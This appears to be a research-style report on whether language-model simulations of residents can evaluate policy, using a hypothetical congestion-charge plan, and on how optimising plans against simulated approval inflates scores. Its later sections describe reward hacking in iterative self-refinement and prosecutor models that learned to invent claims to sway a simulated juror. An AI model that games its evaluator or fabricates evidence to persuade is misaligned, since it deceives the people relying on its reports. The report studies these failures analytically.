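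Raising a model's temperature, which makes its answers more random, doesn't restore the variety found in real people's answers. For Ziaei's most accurate model, raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers. Jang and colleagues calculate that in one case a model would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70–30 split, but the highest available setting is 2.

### Prompts that put one trait first

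Instruction tuning explains why simulated people agree with others in their group, but not why the groups' opinions move apart, which has more to do with the prompt. If an office specifies only a resident's age, sex and political leaning, the model has nothing else on which to base that resident's opinion about parking.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, varied the amount of detail in the prompt while keeping the models the same. They measured how far each country's answers lay from the average across all the countries studied, with the result for real people set to 100 per cent. When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the four models scored between 184 and 501 per cent. When it also gave a long list of personal attributes, they scored between 14 and 59 per cent. The measure grows roughly with the square of the distance, so at 501 per cent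 the countries' simulated answers were a little more than twice as far apart as the real ones.

The same model can exaggerate the differences between countries or nearly erase them, depending on the prompt. This probably explains much of the conflict between studies that found too little difference between groups and those that found too much. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they drew personal attributes from the same list for every country, so an Indian and an Australian persona could be equally likely to get a given job, belief or hobby. Part of the similarity between countries therefore came from how they built the personas.

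The detailed personas also scored best on most standard measures of accuracy, even though they erased most of the differences between countries. An office that chose its simulator by such a measure could end up with a simulated city whose districts all had the same opinion.

### Describing a public and sampling from it

Tuned models are bad at producing varied answers, but they may still contain good information about how people vary. GPT-4o picked 42 in 78 per cent of runs when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues asked it to answer A 70 per cent of the time, it answered A in all 200 runs. But when they asked it to describe the proportions in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30.

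They then tried both methods on 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the usual method, 100 personas each answered every question. In the other, GPT-4o estimated, without personas and in one reply, what percentage of the public would choose each option. The personas' answers had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the direct estimate. Matching the personas to the people who had actually answered each question did not make their answers more accurate.

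When the researchers put a question to the same persona 50 times, the answer never changed in 57 per cent of cases. That would be quite normal for a real individual, since most people repeat their answer if asked twice. But a persona defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party represents thousands of people who disagree with each other, and treating it as one consistent person removes that disagreement.

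If the transport office wants only the level of support, it should ask the simulator for an estimate instead of counting the votes of 1,000 personas. This would be cheaper and, on this evidence, about twice as accurate. The estimate would still be rough, because an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers are in the wrong category.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found a similar pattern in Turkey. Asking for the distribution improved accuracy in three models but made opinions too varied, with a standard deviation 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one. For a past national election, asking for the distribution produced a result very close to the official one, while individual personas gave the largest party 88 per cent of the vote instead of 42.6 per cent. But the election predates the end of the model's training data, so the model could have been repeating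 a known result, which it couldn't do for a new congestion charge.

Özkan also varied details in a question to see whether the estimate would change. An irrelevant change moved the average answer by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from a relevant one. This was only one test of one model. But it suggests that when approval of the congestion charge rose from 54 to 61 per cent after the adviser rewrote the plan, the rise could partly have been a response to different wording.

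Some simulations need separate individuals, for example to let residents talk to each other. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Bang and colleagues warn that variety can also come from mere randomness. In their tests with Qwen, common ways of adding variety, such as a higher temperature or a longer backstory, left simulated people only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people asked again after ten days.

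Their method gives each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party. It then adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, including those for each party. This reproduced the links between opinions better than the other methods did at the same level of consistency. But the adjustment uses real people's answers to the same questions, which a city doesn't have for a plan that nobody has seen.

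None of these repairs makes the simulator more independent of the adviser. A direct estimate recovers information that persona answers lose, but that information still comes from the model's training.

### Who goes missing from the congestion charge?

Suppose that the city has 1,000 residents, half of them drivers, and that the simulation gets the overall result exactly right:

| | Real: for | Real: against | Simulated: for | Simulated: against |
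|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 200 | 300 | 50 | 450 |
| Non-drivers | 300 | 200 | 450 | 50 |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On a yes-or-no question, the total variance depends only on the overall share in favour. With 50 per cent support, it is 0.25 in both the real and simulated cities. In the simulation, the variance within groups falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so the variance between groups rises from 0.01 to 0.16. If a simulation gets the overall share right but understates disagreement within groups, it must also overstate the differences between them.

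The simulation leaves out people whose opinions don't fit their description. It is missing 150 drivers who support the charge, perhaps including a plumber who would gladly pay to spend less time in traffic. It is also missing 150 non-drivers who oppose it, such as a woman whose carer comes by car. Nearly all the remaining drivers and cyclists vote according to stereotype. Van drivers may be affected by both problems, because simulated ones are likely to raise the concerns that other people attribute to van drivers.

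These losses affect the advice as well as the count. The adviser works from the reasons that simulated residents give, and those reasons will include very little about carers or drivers who want emptier roads. It may therefore recommend a discount that many drivers don't need and nothing for people who depend on visits by car. If the simulated drivers then welcome the discount, the adviser will treat their approval as evidence that the problem is solved.

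An adviser with a more accurate picture of the city might flag a result in which 90 per cent of drivers are opposed, but one trained on the same text as the simulated residents would predict that result. A yes-or-no poll of real residents would also find 50 per cent support, so it would not expose the mistake unless it recorded who drives.

Without any new interviews, the office can ask the simulator about drivers as a whole, then about drivers of different ages and districts, and check whether the weighted average of the group answers matches the overall answer. A mismatch means at least one answer is wrong, but the simulator could also pass this check by giving the same answer for every group.

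## Can disagreement among several simulators reveal an error they share?

The office can also check a result without interviews by putting the same plan to several simulators and distrusting the result when they differ. If one predicts 61 per cent support for the congestion charge and another predicts 38 per cent, at least one is badly wrong.

This check can work well on factual questions. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one small model answer questions and measured the probability a second model assigned to each answer. A low probability served as a warning that the answer might be wrong. In their example, the first model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second assigns that year a low probability. They scored the warning by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance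 that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. On a set of exam questions, the second model's warning had an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

When a model is confidently wrong, its own uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistake, but a second model that doesn't make the same mistake can. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUC for detecting errors this way fell to 0.42, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the second model no longer reveals errors when it shares the first one's failures.

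*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to compare models on one practical task, reports a case where this kind of check worked. A faulty translation had already passed as correct, and the error was found only because a second model, tested as a way to save money, gave a different result. As the congestion-charge calculation showed, agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a result is right than disagreement is that something is wrong.

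### What the estimates can't show

Afrin and Shihab prove how little agreement can rule out. Their proof concerns model judges, but it applies to simulators without any change. Write simulator j's estimate of the support for plan a as

sⱼ(a) = t(a) + c(a) + uⱼ(a),

where t is the true support, c is the error that all the simulators share, and uⱼ is the individual error of simulator j. The office sees only s. Now take any quantity h(a), add it to the truth and subtract it from the shared error:

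[t(a) + h(a)] + [c(a) − h(a)] + uⱼ(a) = sⱼ(a).

Every estimate stays the same, and so does every average, correlation and measure of disagreement that the office could calculate from the estimates. The office therefore cannot tell from the estimates alone whether the city's true support is t or t + h.

Suppose three simulators, with individual errors of −3, 0 and +3 points, estimate support for two plans. Both of these invented cities fit their answers:

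| | Flat fee | Fee that rises with distance |
|---|---|---|
| The three estimates | 58, 61, 64 | 51, 54, 57 |
| City A: true support | 60 | 53 |
| City A: shared error | +1 | +1 |
| City B: true support | 45 | 55 |
| City B: shared error | +16 | −1 |

The simulators disagree by the same few points in both cities. In city A, they are nearly right and the flat fee is the more popular plan. In city B, most residents oppose the flat fee and the office would choose the wrong plan.

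A shared error that is the same for every plan, as in city A, doesn't change which plan ranks first. Afrin and Shihab therefore focus on shared errors that vary between plans, and derive a bound on how far a search for the best-scoring plan can exploit them.

The office can estimate the shared error only with outside evidence or an assumption about the errors. Some assumptions are safe but barely narrow the range of possible error. For instance, support must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so an average estimate of 61 can't be more than 61 points too high or 39 points too low. Assuming that the shared error is no larger than it was in last year's surveys would narrow the range much more, but that assumption may be false.

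### One noisy reference, or two

The obvious outside evidence is a survey of real residents, but surveys have errors too. Suppose the survey result is t + n, where n is sampling noise. Subtracting it from a simulator's estimate gives an apparent error of

sⱼ − (t + n) = c + uⱼ − n.

Survey noise n enters every simulator's apparent error as the same −n, so it looks exactly like an error the simulators share. Afrin and Shihab show that noise with variance τ², if unrelated to the simulators' errors, adds τ² to the variance of each apparent error and to the covariance between any two. The noise does not change how much the simulators disagree.

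Sampling noise in a survey can make simulators' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose the office surveys 100 residents about each of many plans. With support near 50 per cent, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and a variance of 25. If two simulators have unrelated errors that also have a standard deviation of 5 points, each simulator's apparent error, measured against the survey, has a variance of 50. The two apparent errors have a covariance of 25 because they share the survey's noise. The office would therefore calculate an error correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0. Faulty answer keys inflate the correlations between models' exam errors in the same way.

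A second reference solves the problem if its noise is unrelated to that of the first. The office measures one simulator's errors against the first survey and the other simulator's errors against the second:

Cov(c + u₁ − n₁, c + u₂ − n₂) = Cov(c + u₁, c + u₂).

The noise terms drop out because they are unrelated to each other and to the simulators' errors. In the example, the covariance falls from 25 to its true value of 0. The calculation needs two references for each of many plans, because one plan is not enough to estimate a covariance.

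If two surveys miss the same people, such as van drivers who never answer surveys, they share an error, which will again look like the simulators' error. A survey and a referendum result would make a better pair. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact answer key and a separate model judge. On artificial data, their method recovered the true variance almost perfectly.

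Good references are harder to find for real tasks. When Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as references, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Policy advice is more like the open-ended prompts. Even on the maths problems, where an answer key served as one reference, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and estimate that they would need about 100,000 for a usefully precise result.

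### Six simulators and twelve countries

The proof does not show how large shared errors are in practice, or whether they tend to be larger where simulators disagree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured both. Six models from four families answered 60 questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries. The questions came from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, so the models' answers could be compared with real people's.

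Zerhoudi distinguishes between levels and contrasts. A level is a quantity in one group, such as the share of Kenyans who choose a particular answer. A contrast is the difference between two groups, such as the gap between Kenya and Japan. Zerhoudi averaged the six models' estimates of each level and contrast, and counted the average as valid if it was within 10 percentage points of the true value.

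Because the surveys and the simulations both have sampling error, some results were too uncertain to classify. Zerhoudi put a 95 per cent interval around each error. A result was valid if the whole interval lay within the 10-point margin, invalid if the whole interval lay outside it, and unresolved otherwise. For example, a result with an error of 7 points is valid if the standard error is 1 point, but unresolved if the standard error is 4 points.

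Disagreement was measured as the average distance of the six estimates from their mean. It predicted invalid levels with an AUC of 0.71 and invalid contrasts with an AUC of 0.87, which means that a randomly chosen invalid contrast had more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one 87 per cent of the time. Using only one model from each family worked just as well.

This is consistent with the proof. The error of the six-model average is the part that the models share, and the proof shows only that this error cannot be found from the estimates alone. In these surveys, the average tended to be wrong on the questions where the models disagreed, but Zerhoudi needed human answers to establish this. An office that relies on the same pattern is assuming that it holds for road charges.

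The pattern is also fragile. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the simulators chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels, which means that among levels, results with more disagreement were more likely to be valid. The transport office's "61 per cent support" is also the level of the simulators' most popular answer.

### How a comparison cancels an error

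Zerhoudi then split the variance of the simulators' errors and found that all six shared 58 per cent of it. Of that shared part, 65 per cent was constant across countries, meaning that the simulators overstated or understated the proportion of people choosing a given answer by the same amount everywhere.

A constant error disappears from a comparison. Suppose that 60 per cent of non-drivers and 40 per cent of drivers support the charge, and that every simulator adds 14 points to both figures:

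Real gap: 60 − 40 = 20

Simulated gap: (60 + 14) − (40 + 14) = 20

Both levels are wrong by 14 points, but the gap between them is exactly right.

The rest of the shared error varied from country to country and made up 21 per cent of the total variance. This part doesn't cancel in a contrast, which contains it twice, once for each country. If the two countries' errors are unrelated, the variance of the shared error falls from 58 per cent of the original total to about 2 × 21 = 42 per cent, which makes the typical error only about 15 per cent smaller. Zerhoudi observed a similar drop, from an average error of 19.9 points for levels to 16.6 points for contrasts. By the same arithmetic, a contrast is more accurate than a level only if the constant part of the shared error has a larger variance than the part that varies.

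If part of the error is the same in every country, researchers can also measure it in some countries and subtract it in others. Zerhoudi calculated the average error for each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Using corrections from unrelated questions instead raised it to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on matching each correction to its question. The error fell by 12.3 points for the third of questions whose errors had been most constant, but by only 1.9 points for the third whose errors had been least constant.

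A city could try this if pollsters had already asked about the same charge in similar cities. A new kind of charge has no such polls, so the city would have to ask its own residents to correct the simulation.

The correction also raises a doubt about Zerhoudi's explanation that disagreement works better for contrasts because the constant shared error, which disagreement can't detect, has cancelled out. If so, removing most of that error from the levels should have made disagreement a better guide to them too, but the AUC barely moved, from 0.72 to 0.71. The correction was imperfect, so the explanation may still be partly right. The evidence that contrasts have smaller errors is stronger than the evidence for why their errors are easier to detect.

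### Sending disputed results to people

An office with a small survey budget might spend it on the results that its simulators dispute most. Zerhoudi tested this on 14,388 contrasts and found that 63.7 per cent of the clear verdicts were invalid. After removing the 20 per cent of contrasts with the most disagreement, as if humans would be surveyed on those instead, 54.8 per cent of the remaining clear verdicts were still invalid.

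Zerhoudi's published shares imply that, among the contrasts sent to humans because the simulators disagreed, more than nine in ten of those with a clear verdict were invalid. But the simulators agreed on so many other invalid contrasts that removing the disputed ones didn't help much. About half of the remaining contrasts had no clear verdict. The office can therefore use disagreement to decide what to ask residents first, but it has no grounds for trusting the rest.

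These results come from questions about countries' opinions, and none measures how people react to a policy. The models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. In a secondary analysis, the two largest models were wrong about as often as the smaller ones, but that is weak evidence about models two generations newer. The 58 and 65 per cent figures could both be quite different for road pricing.

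### When a policy affects groups differently

Cancellation depends on the error being equal on both sides. If it is c₁ for one group and c₂ for the other, the gap is wrong by c₁ − c₂. Suppose the simulators add 14 points to non-drivers' support, but 34 points to drivers' support because they underrate how much drivers mind paying:

Simulated gap: (60 + 14) − (40 + 34) = 0

The office would conclude that driving doesn't affect people's opinion of the charge. This kind of error is likely when a policy costs one group much more than another, because a mistake about how people react to the cost mainly affects the estimates for those who pay it. Errors in opposite directions are even more damaging. In the simulated city where drivers and non-drivers voted according to stereotype, overall support was exactly right, but the gap between the groups was 80 points instead of 20.

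Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, found both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked three recent models to answer as younger and older adults in four European countries and compared the answers with a survey. These are the average scores for France, on a scale from 3 (least lonely) to 9:

| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over | Older minus younger |
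|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |

DeepSeek's scores were about 0.7 points too low for both age groups, so the gap between the groups was almost right. However, one of the three prompt wordings produced too few valid answers from its simulated older respondents. Mistral's scores were almost exactly right for young people but about two points too high for older people, so it reversed the gap.

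GPT-5.6 Terra also reversed the gap in Italy and Poland. It and Mistral overestimated older people's loneliness in all four countries, as a writer relying on the stereotype of the lonely pensioner would. Someone who consulted only those two models about Italy would have seen them wrongly agree that older people are lonelier. Adding DeepSeek would have exposed the error, but only because DeepSeek didn't share it.

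Giving models more information about each person doesn't guarantee that they will reproduce differences between groups accurately, either. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven models the demographic records of real Americans and their answers to eight other questions. The models preserved group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The largest errors concerned religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

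Wang, Shan and Ku also gave the models records from other people chosen at random. The resulting group differences matched the labels in the prompt more closely than they matched the real people whose answers the models were given. A simulator could therefore reproduce a known gap between drivers and non-drivers by reacting to the word "driver" and still be wrong about how drivers would respond to a new fee.

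### Comparing two plans

The office cares most about how two plans compare for the same people. It wants to know how much support a discount for low earners adds, even if the simulator overstates support for everything. This is a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to people's responses, and errors in it may not cancel.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three lightweight models on data from a climate messaging experiment. The experiment showed 59,508 people in 62 countries either one of 11 messages or none. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Choosing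 the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

Differences between countries accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the models' errors on answers, but 12 to 16 per cent for errors on effects. A correction learned in some countries, like Zerhoudi's, may therefore transfer to other countries less well for policy effects than for opinions.

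In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) identify one reason why errors differ between treatments. When a model fills in what a short persona leaves out, it draws on everything else in the prompt, including the treatment. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man becomes a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language and a less active man when the coach speaks in general terms, so the two coaches are advising different people. The same thing could happen when the adviser adds the discount to the congestion charge. A persona with no stated income might answer as a low earner after reading about the discount, and support for the new plan would rise partly because the model had assumed lower incomes for the simulated residents.

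The office can check for this by asking the simulated residents something that the plan can't change, such as what they earned last year. If the answers differ between the two plans, the office is comparing two different populations. It can then write income into every persona and run the comparison again. Lin and colleagues found that specifying traits relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the problem substantially, while specifying less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse. Even if the simulated residents are the same under both plans, the simulators may share an error about how low earners respond to discounts, and this check would not detect it.

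## What happens when the adviser searches for the policy simulated people like best?

Simulation takes so little effort that the transport office can test more than two plans. It can ask the adviser for 100 versions of the congestion charge, with different fees, hours and discounts, and send the council the one the simulated residents like best. That version will probably be better than average, but its score will be too high, even if the simulator's errors average to zero across all 100.

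A design can come first because real residents like it or because the simulator overrates it, and most winners come first partly for both reasons. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The overstatement is the winner's score minus its true value.

### A hundred designs

Suppose that real support for the 100 designs averages 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to real support, and both follow a normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.07 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is

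2.51 × 7.07 = 17.7 points above average.

Real differences in support account for half of the variance in the scores, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real:

17.7 × 25 / (25 + 25) = 8.9 points.

The office sees 57.7 per cent support and expects a comfortable majority, but the design's real support is, on average, 48.9 per cent. The search still helped, because a design picked at random would have had 40 per cent. An office that knew the real support for every design could have found one with about 52.5 per cent.

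A careful office might now ask a second simulator about the winning design. If that simulator's errors have the same variance and correlate with the first one's at r, it will repeat, on average, a share r of the overstatement:

| Who assesses the winning design | Average result |
|---|---|
| The simulator that chose it | 57.7% |
| A second simulator, r = 0.8 | 56.0% |
| A second simulator, r = 0.4 | 52.4% |
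| A second simulator, r = 0 | 48.9% |
| Real residents | 48.9% |

At r = 0.8, the second score is less than two points below the first, so it seems to confirm the first. The independent simulator is right on average because its errors didn't affect which design was chosen, though it can still be off by about 5 points on any one design.

### How much does a longer search add?

Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on the overstatement for a search through K candidates. On average, it is at most

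b + √(2v ln K).

The part of the simulator's error that is the same for every candidate is b, the variance of the part that differs between candidates is v, and ln is the natural logarithm. (If the errors aren't normally distributed, v is a somewhat larger number used in place of the variance.) When an office averages several simulators, v is the variance of their average error.

In the example, b is 0 and v is 25:

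| Number of designs | Winner's reported lead | Real lead | Limit on the overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

In this example, the actual overstatement equals the real lead, so it is well below the limit. The limit allows for the worst case, in which the design with the largest error wins, but a design usually needs some merit to win too.

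On these figures, the overstatement grows slowly during a long search, and the winning design keeps getting better. But the limit depends on assumptions that a city can't easily check. The candidates must come from a known source of drafts, the errors on those drafts must average zero apart from b, and very large errors must be no more common than in a normal distribution. The errors on different designs needn't be independent. The office also needs to know v, which it can't work out from the scores alone.

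The assumption about very large errors matters a great deal. Suppose that one design in 100 has a feature that the simulator overrates by 40 points, such as a promise that nobody would believe in practice. If the office tries ten designs, they will probably not include one with this flaw, and the winner's real lead averages 4.9 points. If it tries 100, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed design almost always wins. The average real lead then falls to 3.9 points, although the reported lead is much larger.

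### Choosing among finished drafts

Picking from a fixed batch of drafts is the mildest form of search. Researchers have measured its effects with reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score a language model's answers.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes on the same collection of web text. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting values and the sample of text they were trained on. The researchers then made five reward models from each language model, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary answers.

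They differed more once one of them did the choosing. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and the others scored its choice. For the largest reward models, these were the average scores:

| Who scores the chosen summary | Average summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
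| Reward models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Measured against the models with different pretraining, the model that made the choice overstated the gain by 0.53, and the models that shared its pretraining overstated it by a little over half as much. Across two tasks and all three model sizes, that share ranged from about 41 to 73 per cent. The real overstatement was probably larger, because even the models with different pretraining had learned from the same web collection and the same human choices. The experiment is old and its models were small, but few later studies separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning as cleanly.

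An office might hope to avoid this by training the second simulator on other data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied a case where that may not work. They looked at software that assigns refugees to the places where they are most likely to find a job, using invented records that resembled American ones and covered 43 locations. Some refugees had better job prospects than others, and some locations offered better prospects, but no refugee was especially suited to any particular location. So with every location full, no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate.

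The researchers trained a prediction model on 33,000 invented refugees and used it to place 1,000 more. When they used a method based on boosted decision trees, as real studies of refugee placement had, the model predicted that employment would rise by about 60 per cent, but the true gain was zero.

They then trained 250 new models on resampled versions of the original records and used them to assess the same placements. All of the false gain remained with LASSO, a regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero, and a large part remained with boosted trees. Little remained with "honest" random forests, which use some records to build each tree and others to estimate outcomes. Bastani and colleagues warn against choosing a method on this basis, because forests still had large errors in other versions of the test.

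Resampled records overlap with the originals. Using entirely separate records removes errors that come from chance, but not errors that come from how a model learns. The researchers prove this with a simple case, which can be adapted to the congestion charge. Suppose support rises evenly from zero to 60 per cent as the share of revenue going to buses rises from zero to 95 per cent. Beyond that point, support drops to zero because too little money is left to run the scheme. A simulator that fits a straight line to evidence from the whole range is typically off by only about 8 points. But it recommends giving all the money to buses and predicts 58.5 per cent support, when the real figure is zero. A second simulator that fits a straight line to completely separate evidence will make the same recommendation and prediction.

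Bastani and colleagues studied conventional prediction models, not language models, and their results don't show that real refugee programmes fail. Researchers behind one of those programmes have since estimated its gains without a predictive model. But using models to judge proposed policies is common. In 53 of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*, the researchers judged their proposed policy with a model, and in 35 of those 53 they used the same model that had chosen the policy.

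### Revising drafts after feedback

An adviser puts more optimization pressure on a simulator when it rewrites the plan after reading the simulated residents' reactions. Karten and colleagues' tax planner, the Onelink-Community platform and the transport office all work in rounds like this.

Suppose the adviser makes ten small variations on its draft in each round and keeps the one with the best score. Each variation changes real support by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and changes the simulator's error by an independent amount with the same standard deviation. In each round, the winning variation raises the score by about 2.2 points but raises real support by only about 1.1. The score therefore overstates real support by about 10.9 points after ten rounds and 21.8 points after 20.

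In this example, doubling the number of rounds doubles the overstatement, while doubling a fixed batch from 100 to 200 designs would raise it only from 8.9 to 9.7 points. Extra rounds have a larger effect because each one starts from a draft that the simulator already overrates and adds a further error.

Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to drafts that depend on earlier scores, but only if the error on the next draft still averages zero given everything so far. An adviser that has read 390 objections is very unlikely to meet that condition. If the simulated residents are too easily pleased by discounts, their objections will have led the adviser to offer one, and its next draft will tend to score too high.

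*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a test of this loop with essays. One language model wrote an essay and revised it over several rounds, with a second model returning comments and a score each time. People scored the essays against the same criteria. The researchers counted a significant divergence between the second model's scores and the human scores as reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws. The hacking is "spontaneous" in that it can happen without training either model.

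### Training the adviser on simulated approval

The strongest optimization pressure comes from training the adviser itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many answers, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If simulated approval provides the score, the adviser will carry what it learned about the simulator into every later plan. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover training in which the conditions on the errors stop holding as the adviser changes.

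Eisenstein and colleagues also tried this with their reward models. They penalised the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, varied the strength of the penalty, and scored the results with a larger reward model. When they trained with the smallest reward models, the larger model's score for summaries rose from −0.97 under the strictest penalty to −0.40 under a weaker one. Under the weakest penalty, it fell to −1.78, lower than under the strictest, even though the training score was still improving.

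With the largest reward models, the judge's score for the summaries kept rising as the penalty weakened. But that judge had been trained on the same human choices as the reward models. When the researchers instead used Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those choices, they found more reward hacking than the first judge's scores had shown. By PaLM 2's ratings, quality fell as training moved the summarising model further from its original behaviour.

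Wei, Desai and colleagues later trained two small Qwen models as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026). A larger Qwen model simulated a juror and reported after each message how likely it was to convict. The prosecutors received a reward only for raising that probability, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting.

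With a sceptical juror, who started at 10 per cent, the smaller prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 to 86 points during training, and the larger one's from 37 to 86. Invented claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to cases about selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which were not in the training.

No real jurors took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether the invented evidence would have persuaded people. The language model that played the juror also did the counting. But the result suggests that if a city trained an adviser this way, it might learn to invent figures for bus use or air quality, because they would easily win over simulated residents who can't check them.

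### Simulated people are too easily persuaded

A search exploits whatever errors a simulator has. Several studies have found one such error, which is that simulated people change their minds too readily.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, looked for ways a chatbot could encourage Americans to live more sustainably. They first compared seven persuasion strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept four. They then tested those four on about 1,200 real people, a matching group of agents with the real participants' profiles, and 1,200 invented personas. Some participants chatted with the bot and others read a fixed text.

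Real people's intentions to behave sustainably rose by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 10.7 points for the agents with real profiles and 18.7 for the invented personas. The paper's adjusted figures imply rises of 1.5, 11.6 and 16.9 points respectively, so the simulations exaggerated the effect, though it is uncertain by how much. Most of the strategies that had done well in simulation had no detectable effect on real people.

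Lin and colleagues' work suggests checking whether the simulated people's personas changed, and both simulated groups failed this check too. A short chat can't change how much single-use plastic someone has already used. Real people's answers about this stayed almost the same, but the simulated groups' answers shifted by about 17 to 21 points.

Doudkin and colleagues didn't test the three rejected strategies on people, so their study doesn't show how much of the overstatement came from selection and how much from a general tendency of simulated people to exaggerate. But other work suggests that this tendency exists. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting headlines, and another in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

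If simulated residents exaggerated every effect by the same factor, the best plan would still rank first. But they may exaggerate their response to a leaflet far more than their response to a new bus lane, because both the leaflet and the simulation consist of text. The adviser would then recommend an information campaign, and a test on the same simulated residents would show it working.

### What does shared lineage add?

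An adviser can learn to exploit errors in simulated people even if it shares no training data with them. PolicySim's bandit, for example, had no pretraining but could still do this. The claim that shared training data adds a further danger rests only on argument so far, and no published experiment seems to have tested it for policy advice.

Even an adviser that writes only one plan has in effect chosen it from the many it could have written, using its own idea of what residents want. Suppose it considers the 100 designs from the example and submits its favourite, and its errors correlate at 0.8 with the simulator's. By the same arithmetic as for two simulators, the simulator will put the plan 16.0 points above average, although its real lead is 8.9. The office would see one plan, one simulation and one good score, with no sign of a search. If the adviser were equally accurate but its errors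 were unrelated to the simulator's, the simulator would report a lead of 8.9 points on average.

The adviser's own review is also less useful when the adviser is related to the simulator. If the office chooses the plan by its simulator score and then asks the adviser whether a reported lead of 17.7 points is plausible, an unrelated adviser will estimate the lead at 8.9 points on average and might question the score. A related adviser will estimate 16.0 points and have little reason to question it.

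Training on simulated approval may make this worse by weakening an adviser's ability to review its own work. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether false claims from the trials were true, models from later in the training accepted more of the same claims than earlier ones did. However, the prosecutors and the juror were all Qwen models, so the experiment can't show whether prosecutors from another model family would have stayed better at recognising false claims.

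Shared training data should matter less the longer the adviser searches, because an adviser built from different data can find the same weaknesses in the simulated people with enough rounds of feedback. It should therefore matter most when an office tests only a few drafts, which is also when the office has the least reason to suspect a problem.

### Can the office protect itself?

The office could keep one simulator out of the search and use it only to assess the final plan. This works to the extent that its errors are unrelated to those of the simulators that guided the search. At r = 0.8, the check removes only a fifth of the overstatement, so a small drop in the score is little reassurance. The check also becomes less effective with repeated use, because the held-out simulator becomes part of the search if the office has the adviser revise the plan each time it scores poorly.

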